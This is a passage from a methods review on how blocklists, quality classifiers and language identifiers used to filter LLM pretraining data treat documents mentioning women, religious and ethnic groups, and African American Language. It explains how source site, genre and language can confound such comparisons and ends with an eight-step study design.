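Word lists and toxicity classifiers probably remove more mentions of women because of the subjects women's names appear with. The most frequent matches from C4's blocklist were sexual words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Hatebase's most frequent matches included "married to", a phrase that could appear in any biography.

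Both quality classifiers were more likely to keep sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The WebText-based one, for example, kept 69% of them, compared with 55% of all sentences. This can't explain why mentions of women did better, though, because the other filters flagged only a few per cent of mentions of either sex.

The reason for the men's higher removal rate is unknown because Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't break down the quality classifiers' removals by occupation. Sports pages could well contribute, since they contain so many men's names, but Gururangan and colleagues found that a similar filter gave high scores to student opinion pieces about sport. Pages that only list results might still score badly, which could be checked by reading a sample of the removed pages.

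The quality classifiers also changed the balance of mentions much more than C4's blocklist did. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The published rates imply that this share rises to 24.7% after the WebText-based classifier and falls to 21.2% after the blocklist.

These figures count mentions, so a page with 200 footballers' names counts 200 times as much as a page with one. A few large sports or genealogy sites could therefore account for much of the gap between men and women. The WebText-based quality classifier was also stricter than the Wikipedia-based one, removing about 42% of all mentions compared with about 15%, so their results may differ partly because of strictness and not only because of the reference text. The paper reports the share of mentions removed, which doesn't show how far apart the average scores are.

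### Identity terms and C4's blocklist

Dodge and colleagues studied mentions of groups, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim", rather than named individuals. They compared C4 with its version from before blocklist filtering and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each identity term and removal by the blocklist. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were independent. The blocklist removed about 7.6% of all documents. If it removed 30% of the documents that mention some term, that would be about four times the overall rate, and the PMI would be about the logarithm of 4.

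Terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest PMI, well above terms for race and ethnicity. Document length is unlikely to explain why "lesbian" ranks so far above "Asian". Long documents are more likely to contain both an identity term and a banned word, but that would raise the PMI of every term.

The blocklist removed some documents that its makers would probably have wanted to keep. In a random sample of 50, Dodge and colleagues judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The blocklist includes the word "sex", which may be why such pages were removed. Because the sample was so small, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

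The same percentages mean that most of the removed documents in the sample were offensive or sexual. The PMI is therefore high both because many web pages that use these words are pornographic and because the blocklist also removes ordinary pages about gay people. It does not measure writing quality, since a single banned word is enough to remove a well-written article.

The blocklist also wrongly removed pages about subjects other than sexuality. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The blocklist could therefore also remove good documents about groups that people often discuss in medical or legal writing.

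### Older evidence about authors

The two studies that people often cite first on this subject show how strongly a document's topic can affect its score. However, they examine who wrote the documents, and neither compares documents by the groups they mention. Both also predate the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers.

In the AboutMe study, Lucy and colleagues scored pages from 10.3 million websites with several filters and simulated discarding the lowest-scoring 10% under each. Their copy of GPT-3's filter would have discarded 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. It gave its highest scores to pages by correspondents, game developers and historians. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak. The study did not examine race or gender, because few people state them on their websites.

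Lucy and colleagues built two filters from Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other a perplexity measure. Across 50 topics, the two filters' average scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38. Two studies that both use a "Wikipedia-based" filter may therefore rank documents about the same group quite differently.

Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 school newspaper articles and compared 968 of the schools in a regression. With other school and neighbourhood features held constant, a school's average score rose by one percentage point for every additional 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a degree, and by about the same amount for every doubling of local house prices. All the features together explained only 14% of the variation in average scores between schools.

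Topic had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjustment for length and the use of pronouns. Pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food, and pieces in a topic whose most typical words were "people", "women" and "media" scored 20 points higher. This last result is closer to a comparison of documents that do and don't mention a group, but an automatic topic model defined the category, and many of its articles may not be about women.

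The scores didn't track accuracy or human grading well either. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay prompt predicted the filter's score far better than the marks did. Documents about a group that appears mainly in political news could therefore score well on a filter like this even if much of the coverage were false.

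### Dialect, and a detector that is usually wrong

Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American Language. Their detector, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, estimates how likely a document is to belong to each of four varieties of English. It classified 0.12% of Dolma's documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, or 15,907 documents out of 1.8 billion. In a sample of FineWeb, the share was about 0.03%. The education filter used to make FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb therefore seems to have cut the share to about a thirtieth.

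The detector makes so many mistakes that these percentages are hard to interpret. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers whether texts from C4 contained any recognisable features of the dialect.

| Detector's probability | Documents in C4 | Share in which the judges found the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
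| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector's error rate was highest, at 77%, in the band where it was most confident, and was 55% in the lowest band. Weighted by the number of documents in each band, the overall error rate was about 58%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne, and one was a text in Hawaiian Creole.

The bands add up to about 60,000 documents, but the study counted 280,604 in C4, so most of that total appears to come from documents with probabilities below 0.5, which the judges did not check. The study also doesn't estimate how much African American Language the detector missed, so the true shares could be lower or higher than the published ones.

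The errors also affect an earlier result about the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues used the same detector and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents classified as African American Language and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The counts from Deas and colleagues imply a similar rate of 37% for African American Language, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both figures include the detector's mistakes. Pages stuffed with search terms may be especially likely to contain a banned word.

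Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters, including the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, on texts from RedPajama-v2. They compared texts classified as African American Language with texts in White Mainstream English, the variety that American schools and newspapers treat as standard. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that use Wikipedia as their reference text, so the choice of filter can change which texts score lower for dialect too.

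This test used only texts that the detector gave a probability of at least 0.8 of being African American Language. In C4, the judges confirmed that label for only about 30% of such texts. If the detector did no better on RedPajama-v2, most of the texts it labelled African American Language were something else, such as lists of search terms, which the filters may have been right to score low. The texts in the first set were also about a third shorter on average, and many quality filters give shorter texts lower scores.

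A second test used conversation transcripts, tweets and hip-hop lyrics from chosen sources, which avoided the detector's errors on web pages. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above the other two, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Genre therefore affects scores within the dialect, but the test had no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it can't separate the effect of the dialect from that of genre.

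Neither test measures how filters treat documents about Black Americans, since news reports about them are mostly in standard English.

### The missing measurements

The evidence on mentions is enough to reject the idea that filters in general penalise one sex, but it is much weaker for ethnic and religious groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier's post-colonial category combines people from many countries, so its average could hide a low score for one nationality. Dodge and colleagues searched for terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", but they tested only a word list. None of these studies reports a quality score for documents that mention Uyghurs, Tibetans or Falun Gong.

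Studies of mentions also haven't used the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifiers, although Deas and colleagues ran both on dialect text. None of these studies compares groups by error counts or by vulnerabilities in code.

Stranisci and Hardmeier have published their code and their database of people, so another team could extend the experiment with fairly little effort. The team could run the two newer classifiers on the same crawl files, add a list of group names, and save each page's score and web address to compare pages within the same site. Counting each page once would keep long lists of names from dominating the result.

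## How much of a difference comes from the source site?

People discuss different groups on different websites, and websites differ in quality, so documents about a group can be worse on average because of where they appear. About half of the variation in quality scores is between sites, so this effect could be large.

In this invented example, documents have scores from 0 to 100 and come from only two sites:

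| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents from a newspaper | 30% | 70% |
| Share of documents from a forum | 70% | 30% |
| Average score in the newspaper | 58 | 60 |
| Average score on the forum | 38 | 40 |
| Average score overall | 44 | 54 |

The raw difference is −10 points, but within each site, documents about group A score only 2 points lower than those about group B, so the adjusted difference is −2. The other 8 points arise because people discuss group A mostly on the forum.

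### How much scores vary between sites

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, published in October 2026, Malte Ostendorff scored 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers. A host is a website as identified by the host name in its address, such as www.nytimes.com. For each classifier, Ostendorff calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that lies between hosts:

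ICC = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

An ICC of 0 would mean that knowing a page's host doesn't help predict its score, and an ICC of 1 would mean that all pages on a host have the same score. At 0.5, half of the variance in scores comes from differences between hosts and half from differences between pages on the same host.

The ICC ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 across the ten classifiers. Four of them score how closely a page fits a topic, such as medicine, but general quality classifiers gave similar results. Ostendorff also published the variances for a smaller sample of about 104,000 documents:

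| Classifier | Variance between hosts | Variance within hosts | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC quality | 0.0195 | 0.0105 | 0.65 |
| DCLM | 0.0596 | 0.0461 | 0.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu (fastText imitation) | 0.0131 | 0.0109 | 0.55 |
| GneissWeb quality | 0.0154 | 0.0181 | 0.46 |

Differences between hosts could affect a comparison of groups. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the ICC is 0.5. Host averages then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If people discuss a group mainly on hosts that are one standard deviation below the average host, documents about that group will score about 7 points below average, even if they score the same on average as other documents on those hosts.

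How much of the difference between two groups comes from the source site depends on which hosts discuss each group, as well as on the ICC. Even with an ICC of 0.5, none of the difference comes from the source site if the same hosts discuss both groups in the same proportions, but all of it may if the groups appear on very different hosts. The ICC also doesn't show why hosts differ. Most hosts publish mainly in one language and a few genres, so part of the variation between hosts comes from language and genre.

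### What a few pages reveal about a site

Ostendorff also tested how well a few pages from a host predict the quality of the rest, measured as the share of pages that scored above 0.5. The share in a sample of three pages had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share in the host's remaining pages. The correlation rose to 0.57 with five pages and levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages.

A correlation of 0.53 is too low to judge a single site, but the errors largely cancel out over hundreds of sites. A researcher can therefore estimate cheaply how much of a difference between groups comes from the source site:

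1. List the hosts of the documents that mention each group.
2. Score three to five random pages from each host that mention neither group.
3. Average these scores for each group, giving each host a weight equal to its share of the group's documents.
4. Subtract one group's average from the other's.

In the invented example, suppose pages about other subjects average 59 in the newspaper and 39 on the forum. The average is then 45 for group A's sites and 53 for group B's. The difference of −8 matches the part of the raw difference that came from the mix of sites.

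This estimate can't replace a comparison of pages within each site, because about half of the variation is within sites. A newspaper may discuss one group mainly in long features and another mainly in readers' letters, and random pages from the newspaper would not show this difference. Ostendorff also warns that three pages may not be enough for every host. The study used pages that Common Crawl had already selected and excluded hosts with fewer than three documents in the sample.

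### "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4

The best published example of a group difference that varies by source site is in sentiment. Dodge and colleagues found that paragraphs in C4 containing "Jewish" had a larger share of positive words than paragraphs containing "Arab". They then repeated the count for two large news sites, the New York Times and Al Jazeera.

Their main word list came from SocialSent, a set of sentiment lexicons for different Reddit forums. They averaged the scores of words that appeared in at least 40 of these lexicons, removed overtly ethnic terms by hand, and kept the 250 most positive and 250 most negative words. The percentages below are the share of positive words among all words on the list:

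| Source | "Jewish" | "Arab" | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| New York Times | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

The gap in positive sentiment between paragraphs containing "Jewish" and those containing "Arab" was smaller in the New York Times than in C4 as a whole, and it disappeared in Al Jazeera. Sentiment differed much more between the two sites than between the two names. Paragraphs containing "Jewish" were 31.5 points less positive in Al Jazeera than in the New York Times, and those containing "Arab" were 26.7 points less positive.

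The differences between sites are large enough that a modest difference in the mix of sites could produce the whole gap in C4. As a simplified example, every site could be either like the New York Times, with 74% positive words for both names, or like Al Jazeera, with 42.5% for both. If sites like Al Jazeera supplied 3% of the words for "Jewish" and 26% of those for "Arab", the totals would be about 73% and 66%, almost exactly what Dodge and colleagues found. They did not publish the real mix, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

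The site results are based on little text. For the whole corpus, Dodge and colleagues counted 3.4 million positive or negative words near "Jewish" and 1.2 million near "Arab". For individual sites, the counts ranged from about 1,600 ("Jewish" in Al Jazeera) to 7,900 ("Arab" in the New York Times). If every word were an independent observation, the margin of error would be about 3 points for the Al Jazeera gap and about 2 for the New York Times gap. The true margins are wider because words from the same article tend to share the same sentiment.

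We also can't tell from two sites how much of the 7.5-point gap would remain after adjusting for source site. That would require measuring the gap within each of many sites, and these two supplied less than 2% of the words counted for either name. The gap also depends on the word list. With two other lists, it was only 1.4 and 2.0 points across the whole corpus. Dodge and colleagues reported single-site results only for the list that gave the largest gap.

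### The matching bias in UnifiedQA

Dodge and colleagues chose these two names because of the bias they had found in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model fine-tuned from T5, which was pretrained on C4. They tested the model on 15 ethnicities, with questions such as which of two people was a bad driver. They counted how often it favoured each ethnicity, either by choosing it for a positive description or by choosing the other ethnicity for a negative one. A model with no preference would score 50% for each. UnifiedQA scored 67.1% for "Jewish", the highest of the 15, and 37.0% for "Arab", the second lowest.

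The model's bias is therefore in the same direction as the gap in C4, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. They picked the two names from the extremes of the model's results and didn't train a model on altered data. UnifiedQA's fine-tuning data could also have contributed to the bias. Dodge and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce such a bias by choosing which sites to train on, but they expect that controlling many biases at once this way would be very hard.

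### Later studies of sentiment

Later studies measured sentiment or attitudes towards more groups but did not separate results by site. Elazar and colleagues compared the average sentiment of sentences containing terms for gender, religion and race across whole corpora. Sentences with terms such as "black man" were more negative than the others in every corpus, and most terms had similar averages across corpora.

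Since the corpora draw on different sources, from web pages to academic papers, this is some evidence that the mix of sites doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the tool may explain part of it, because if its dictionary gave the word "black" a negative score, the same pattern would appear in every corpus. Dodge and colleagues avoided this problem by removing ethnic terms from their list.

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a more careful measurement in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. They took sentences from more than three million English Common Crawl documents and used one model to check that a word such as "white" referred to people. A second model classified the sentence's portrayal of those people as positive, neutral or negative. Among terms for race and ethnicity, "white" had the largest share of negative sentences,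 at over 20%.

The words most typical of these negative sentences included "supremacist", "pleaded", "guilty" and "murdered", which suggests that many of the sentences came from political commentary and court reports. If so, the result depends partly on how many news sites are in the sample. A breakdown by host would show whether it does.

### What carries over from sentiment to quality

Sentiment is separate from quality, so none of these figures can be used as a quality score. For example, Al Jazeera's low share of positive words probably reflects how much it reports on war.

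To apply the same method to quality, a researcher could replace the share of positive words with a classifier score or an error rate, then compare two groups across the corpus and within each site. Ostendorff's results make the mix of sites as serious a concern for quality as for sentiment. But after adjusting for site, the difference between groups could be smaller or larger than the raw difference, or in the opposite direction.

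### Where comparisons within sites fail

Many sites mention only one of the groups being compared. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents about Uyghurs, of which 4,000 are on news sites that also cover Tibetans. The other 6,000 are on Uyghur community sites, advocacy sites and small blogs that never mention Tibetans. A comparison of the two groups within sites would use only the 4,000 documents from news sites, and the result might not hold for the other 6,000. A study should therefore report what share of each group's documents the comparison included.

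Comparing pages about Uyghurs with pages on the same host that mention neither group would include some of the missing sites, though not those devoted entirely to Uyghurs.

A small sample of a crawl makes this problem worse. Ostendorff's sample averaged fewer than six documents per host, so very few of its hosts would mention both of the groups being compared. It is better to choose the hosts first and then collect all their pages. Common Crawl's index makes this possible because it lists every page's host and where the page is stored in the archive, as Hugging Face explains in a guide to the April 2026 crawl.

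The index also records the registered domain, but this is a poor substitute for the host on publishing platforms. Each blog on blogspot.com has its own host name, and Common Crawl's statistics for its December 2025 crawl list 19.4 million blogspot.com pages on 243,824 hosts. Grouping pages by registered domain would treat all these blogs as one site. On platforms that keep all users on one host, such as Reddit, even grouping by host would combine thousands of authors. The rest of the address can help there, for example by identifying the forum.

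Copied text causes a different problem, because the site hosting it did not write it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets for near-copies and found that 18.9% closely matched an article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many matching articles would have been outside it. In a check of 150 matching pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were other syndicated material. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices.

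A local newspaper might print agency reports about Uyghurs but send its own reporters to cover the town's Somali community. Comparing documents about the two groups within the newspaper's site would then measure the difference between agency and local writing. If 50 newspapers print the same agency report, it will also look like evidence from 50 separate sites.

Removing duplicates solves only part of this problem. *Olmo 3* reports that removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages cut its web data from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. This stops a report published by 50 newspapers from being counted 50 times, but the remaining copy may come from any of them, so its host still doesn't identify the author. *Infini-News* keeps duplicates, so a researcher can find the copies and label them as agency text before comparing sites.

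Reworded copies are much harder to find. In a test, the detector that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that three language models had reworded.

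## How much of a difference comes from genre and language?

Comparing pages within a site doesn't hold genre constant, because a newspaper's site may carry reports, readers' comments and personal ads. Most sites use one main language, but the languages people use to write about a group vary from group to group. Language can change a classifier's scores enough to reverse a comparison.

### Religion and dating sites

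FineWeb contains a good example of a genre effect. Penedo and colleagues took a sample of about ten billion tokens and examined which words appear in the same documents as six terms for religious groups. They used TF-IDF, a score that is high when a word is frequent in a document but rare in the corpus. One common version is

TF-IDF = share of the document's words × log(all documents / documents containing the word)

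If "dating" makes up 5% of a page's words and appears in 1% of all documents, it scores 0.05 × log(100), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. "The" scores almost zero because nearly every document contains it. The analysis had four steps:

1. List every word that occurs at least twice in the sample.
2. Collect the documents that contain a given term, such as "jewish".
3. Calculate the TF-IDF of each word in those documents.
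4. Subtract the word's average across the six terms, to find the words most typical of each.

These are some of the values from the third step:

| Word | jewish | christian | muslim | hindu | buddhist | atheist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dating | 0.212 | 0.192 | 0.164 | 0.146 | 0.133 | 0.009 |
| singles | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.002 |
| personals | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
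| god | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.080 |

"Dating" scores more than 20 times as high with "jewish" as with "atheist". "God" scores three times as high with "atheist" as with "christian". Genre can explain the second result, since people who use the word "atheist" are often arguing about religion, while many pages that contain "christian" seem to be ads for dating sites.

Dating pages could lower a group's average quality score. Suppose dating pages average 0.5 on FineWeb-Edu's scale of 0 to 5 and all other pages average 1.5, whichever group they mention. If dating pages make up 20% of the documents containing "jewish" and 1% of those containing "atheist", the averages are 1.30 and 1.49. The gap of 0.19 comes entirely from the different shares of dating pages, not from the quality of articles on Judaism.

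The real share of dating pages is unknown, because a high average TF-IDF for "dating" can come from a few pages that repeat the word constantly or from many that use it once or twice. But "Jewish" and "christian" have similar values for "dating" in the table, so dating pages should distort a comparison between them less than a comparison of either with "atheist".

### How an education filter changes the mix

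Penedo and colleagues found that the associations in FineWeb-Edu were "less tied to intimacy" than those in FineWeb. In their gender examples, "woman" went with words like "dating" and "love" in FineWeb, but with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother" in FineWeb-Edu. They don't give values for religion in the filtered corpus, but the filter probably also removed many dating pages that mention religions. A gap between two religions could therefore shrink after filtering even if the remaining pages are unchanged.

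The evidence that the filter favors education and history over business, entertainment and travel is based on 50,000 documents from each corpus. The team grouped them by content, had a language model label the 100 densest clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the two corpora. If travel pages make up more of the writing about Tibetans than of the writing about Uyghurs, documents about Tibetans will tend to score lower for that reason.

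The team also trained models on each corpus and measured their perplexity on text from known sources (lower means that the model predicts the text better):

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles in the category "Allah" | 14.1 | 10.8 |
| Scientific papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting encyclopedia articles about Islam but worse at predicting Reddit posts. The filter may therefore have changed which kind of writing about Muslims is most common in the training data, as well as how much of it there is.

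### Sentiment in different corpora

The collections in *The Pile* range from court opinions to film subtitles. For each religious term, the paper averages the sentiment of words that occur in the same sentence. "Buddhist" had the highest average, followed by "Hindu", "Christian", "Atheist", "Muslim" and "Jew". The paper suggests that "Jew" came last because of its history as a pejorative. Dodge and colleagues found that the words around "Jewish" in C4 were mostly positive. The corpora and methods differ, but people also use the two words in different settings, so a study of quality should report results for "Jew" and "Jewish" separately.

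The adjectives most typical of each term also show a mixture of genres. For "Buddhist" they include "static", "final", "private" and "udisplaycontext", which are programming terms, probably from code that handles the Buddhist calendar. For "Hindu" they include "single" and "free", which may come from dating sites. The analysis therefore included some text that was not about Buddhists or Hindus.

*The Pile* also breaks down sentiment for religions by collection, but it divides the values in each collection by the largest value in that collection. Readers can therefore compare how the religions rank in court opinions and in subtitles, but can't tell which collection is more negative.

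For race, the average sentiment was −0.148 for phrases such as "black man", −0.114 for "white", −0.028 for "Asian" and −0.024 for "Hispanic". Elazar and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of the words around a phrase, and most of their terms were neutral or slightly positive, even in The Pile. Whether a group's average is above or below zero therefore depends on the method. But terms with "black" were the most negative with both methods, and in every corpus that Elazar and colleagues tested.

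A pattern that appears in every corpus is unlikely to come from one corpus's filter, although the corpora aren't independent. Elazar and colleagues found that half of RedPajama's distinct documents originate from C4. The pattern could also come from a genre that all the corpora contain, such as crime reporting. Crime reporting can't easily explain the pattern in the two collections of academic papers they examined, but studies of discrimination or disease might.

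A researcher can check whether the word "black" itself lowers the sentiment tool's score by scoring the phrase "black man" on its own. If the score is negative, the researcher can replace the phrase with a neutral word in every sentence and repeat the analysis.

### Labels for topic and format

Comparing documents of the same genre requires a genre label for each one. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) created two sets of 24 labels for web pages. The topic labels describe a page's subject, such as health. The format labels describe its style, purpose and setting, such as academic writing, a tutorial or a question-and-answer forum. They used a large Llama model to label sample pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce those labels. They have released the classifiers and a labelled corpus of 200 billion tokens.

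Holding a page's topic constant does little to hold its format constant. Wettig and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.10 between topic and format labels, on a scale where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that each determines the other. Grouping pages automatically by content doesn't help much either, since such clusters overlapped far more with topic (0.46) than with format (0.13). The FineWeb clusters come from a similar method, so they probably show changes in topic better than changes in format.

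Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from its preference for certain topics and formats. They trained a model on pages chosen without FineWeb-Edu's filter but with the same mix of topics and formats it would have produced. This preserved up to 84% of the filter's gain on benchmarks. The same experiment with DCLM's filter worked considerably less well. A gap between groups in FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores may therefore come largely from differences in topic and format.

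Other corpora also have labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens with two sets of document-type labels, one of which copies the format labels from *Organize the Web*. It labels content quality separately. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) uses 25 registers (a linguistic term close to genre) in nine main categories. Its classifier was trained on hand-labelled pages and covers 16 languages, and the project extended the labels to many more. In the English data, 23.6% of documents received more than one label, and these could form a separate category.

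With these labels, a researcher can compare travel guides that mention Tibetans with travel guides that mention Uyghurs, and news reports with news reports. Three problems remain:

- **Broad labels.** Two documents with the same label can still differ in genre. A news label may cover both a two-line agency report and a long investigation.
- **Small samples.** The two sets of labels produce 576 combinations. A thousand documents about a group would average fewer than two per combination, so a study of a small group needs to merge some labels.
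- **Labels that measure quality.** If a label set has a category for spam, comparing only within categories hides the fact that one group appears in spam more often.

### English and non-English pages

Many quality classifiers learned from English examples, but they will return a score for text in any language. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* compared about 13,700 mainly English hosts with 14,200 others. These are the medians of the hosts' scores:

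| Classifier | English hosts | Non-English hosts |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.0005 | 0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC quality | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| FineWeb-Edu (fastText imitation) | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The typical non-English host scored higher than 90% of English hosts on DCLM's classifier, but lower than the typical English host on Nemotron-CC's. Neither result shows whether the English or non-English pages are better.

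The way fastText works may explain DCLM's scores. The classifier averages the contributions of a text's words to get a value, z, which is far below zero for ordinary English web text. Foreign words that were rare or absent in the classifier's training data would contribute little, leaving z near zero and the score near 0.5. The published medians are consistent with this explanation: they correspond to a z of about −7.6 for English hosts and −0.9 for the others.

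If that is right, even a little foreign text could raise a page's score. Suppose a tenth of a page's words are foreign and the two parts of the page have those typical values. Then z is 0.9 × (−7.6) + 0.1 × (−0.9), or about −6.9, and the score is 0.001, twice the English median. If half the words are foreign, the score is 0.014, 28 times the median. An English article about Uyghur poetry could score higher just because it prints the poems in the original.

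Language can also reverse a comparison between groups. In this example, 30% of the documents that mention a group are not in English, compared with 2% of the comparison documents. Within each language, the two sets are equally good. The calculation uses Ostendorff's mean scores for English and non-English hosts:

| Classifier | Documents about the group | Comparison documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
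| DCLM | 0.139 | 0.048 | +0.091 |
| Nemotron-CC quality | 0.484 | 0.537 | −0.053 |
| FineWeb-Edu (fastText imitation) | 0.221 | 0.220 | +0.001 |

The documents about the group score higher on DCLM's classifier, lower on Nemotron-CC's and about the same on the third. These differences come entirely from language.

Ostendorff's data contain a small reversal of this kind. Across all hosts, those more central in the web's network of links had slightly lower DCLM scores (a correlation of −0.083). But the correlation was positive among English hosts (0.064) and among non-English hosts (0.017). Language may also help explain why the DCLM and Nemotron-CC scores had a correlation of −0.459 across 462,494 documents in many languages. A researcher could check this by calculating the correlation for English documents alone.

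### Tibetans and Uyghurs in several languages

People write about Tibetans and Uyghurs in English, in Chinese and in the groups' own languages. A search for "Uyghur" will find English articles but miss most Chinese ones, which use 维吾尔. The usual Chinese term for Tibetans is 藏族, but searching for its first character alone would produce many false matches, because that character also means "hide" or "store".

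Documents in a group's own language are even harder to compare. A Tibetan-language page about the weather wouldn't need to mention Tibetans, so the pages that do mention them may be mostly about politics, history or culture. Tibetan and Chinese are also written without spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces may treat a whole clause as one word, which distorts both fastText scores and error rates per 1,000 words.

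English corpora leave out most of these documents, but their language filters also affect English pages. FineWeb keeps a page only if a language identifier gives English a score of at least 0.65. Long quotations in Uyghur might push an otherwise passing English article below that threshold. Lucy and colleagues found that language identifiers gave their lowest scores to English-language sites from Asia, which could put English pages by Tibetan exiles in India at a disadvantage.

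Language identifiers are least reliable for rare languages. *The Pile* estimates that 97.4% of its text is English but warns that the same method allows no reliable conclusions about languages with little online text. Even a low error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Suppose 1,000 pages in a crawl of 100 million are in Uyghur, and an identifier finds 950 of them but also labels one in 20,000 of the other pages as Uyghur. That adds about 5,000 false matches, so 84% of the pages labelled Uyghur are not in Uyghur. If many of the mislabelled pages contain garbled characters, Uyghur text will appear to be of low quality.

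Such errors should be rarer for Tibetan because its script is distinctive, although Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, also uses it. Uyghur is usually written in a form of the Arabic script, but some websites use Latin letters, which could make it easier to confuse with Uzbek or Turkish.

Translations are a separate problem because comparing only English documents doesn't remove them. For example, a Chinese news site may publish English versions of its articles about Uyghurs, and awkward phrasing in them could lower the group's average error-based score. Many multilingual sites mark the language version in the web address, such as with "/en/", so a researcher can find some translations and report them separately.

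Translating every document into English so that one classifier can score them all would make the scores depend on the translation software as well as the documents. If the software handles Chinese better than Tibetan, Chinese-language documents about Tibetans would score higher than equally good ones that Tibetans wrote in their own language.

### Classifiers for many languages

Classifiers trained on several languages are a better option than those trained on English. Turki and colleagues trained one on many languages and used it to choose Chinese pages for training a small language model. The model averaged 42.4% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 41.9% when a Chinese-only classifier chose the pages and 40.2% with no quality filter. The pattern was similar for Spanish.

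The classifiers also worked on a language they had not been trained on. A model trained on French pages chosen by a Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic classifier did slightly better on average than one trained on pages chosen by a French classifier. This is encouraging for languages with few good examples, but Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the classifiers detect quality or just shared formatting. Their positive examples included Wikipedia text and chatbot instructions, which look similar in many languages. A Uyghur page might therefore score well mainly because it is laid out like an encyclopedia entry.

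A classifier that ranks pages well within a language may still give scores that aren't comparable between languages. The Nordic classifier separated good French examples from ordinary web pages almost perfectly, yet gave 90% of French web pages a score below 0.027. With a threshold of 0.5 for every language, almost all French web pages would count as low quality. Converting scores to percentiles within each language avoids this error, but the percentiles can't be used to compare quality between languages.

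The classifiers tested by Turki and colleagues and the HPLT register labels are also limited by language coverage. Both rely on XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on 100 languages, including Uyghur but not Tibetan. For Tibetan pages, fluent readers' ratings of a small sample would be more trustworthy than either.

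## How should the comparison be designed and calculated?

Source site, genre and language can each produce a gap in quality between documents about two groups. A study therefore needs to settle how it will treat them before anyone sees a score. From the question to the reported number, the procedure has eight steps:

1. State the question, since it determines which features to adjust for, if any.
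2. Write down the search terms, comparison groups, quality measures, adjustments and treatment of duplicates.
3. Sample documents from the crawl before any quality filter has run, and record each one's host, genre, language, date and length.
4. Check a random sample of the matches by hand, separately for each group.
5. Score every document with several measures.
6. Calculate the raw difference and then the adjusted difference.
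7. Correct for scoring errors, and calculate margins of error that allow for documents from the same host.
8. Repeat the analysis with other comparison groups, with placebo terms and without the largest hosts.

The report should give both differences with their margins of error, the number of documents and hosts used to calculate them, and the share of documents that the adjustment excluded.

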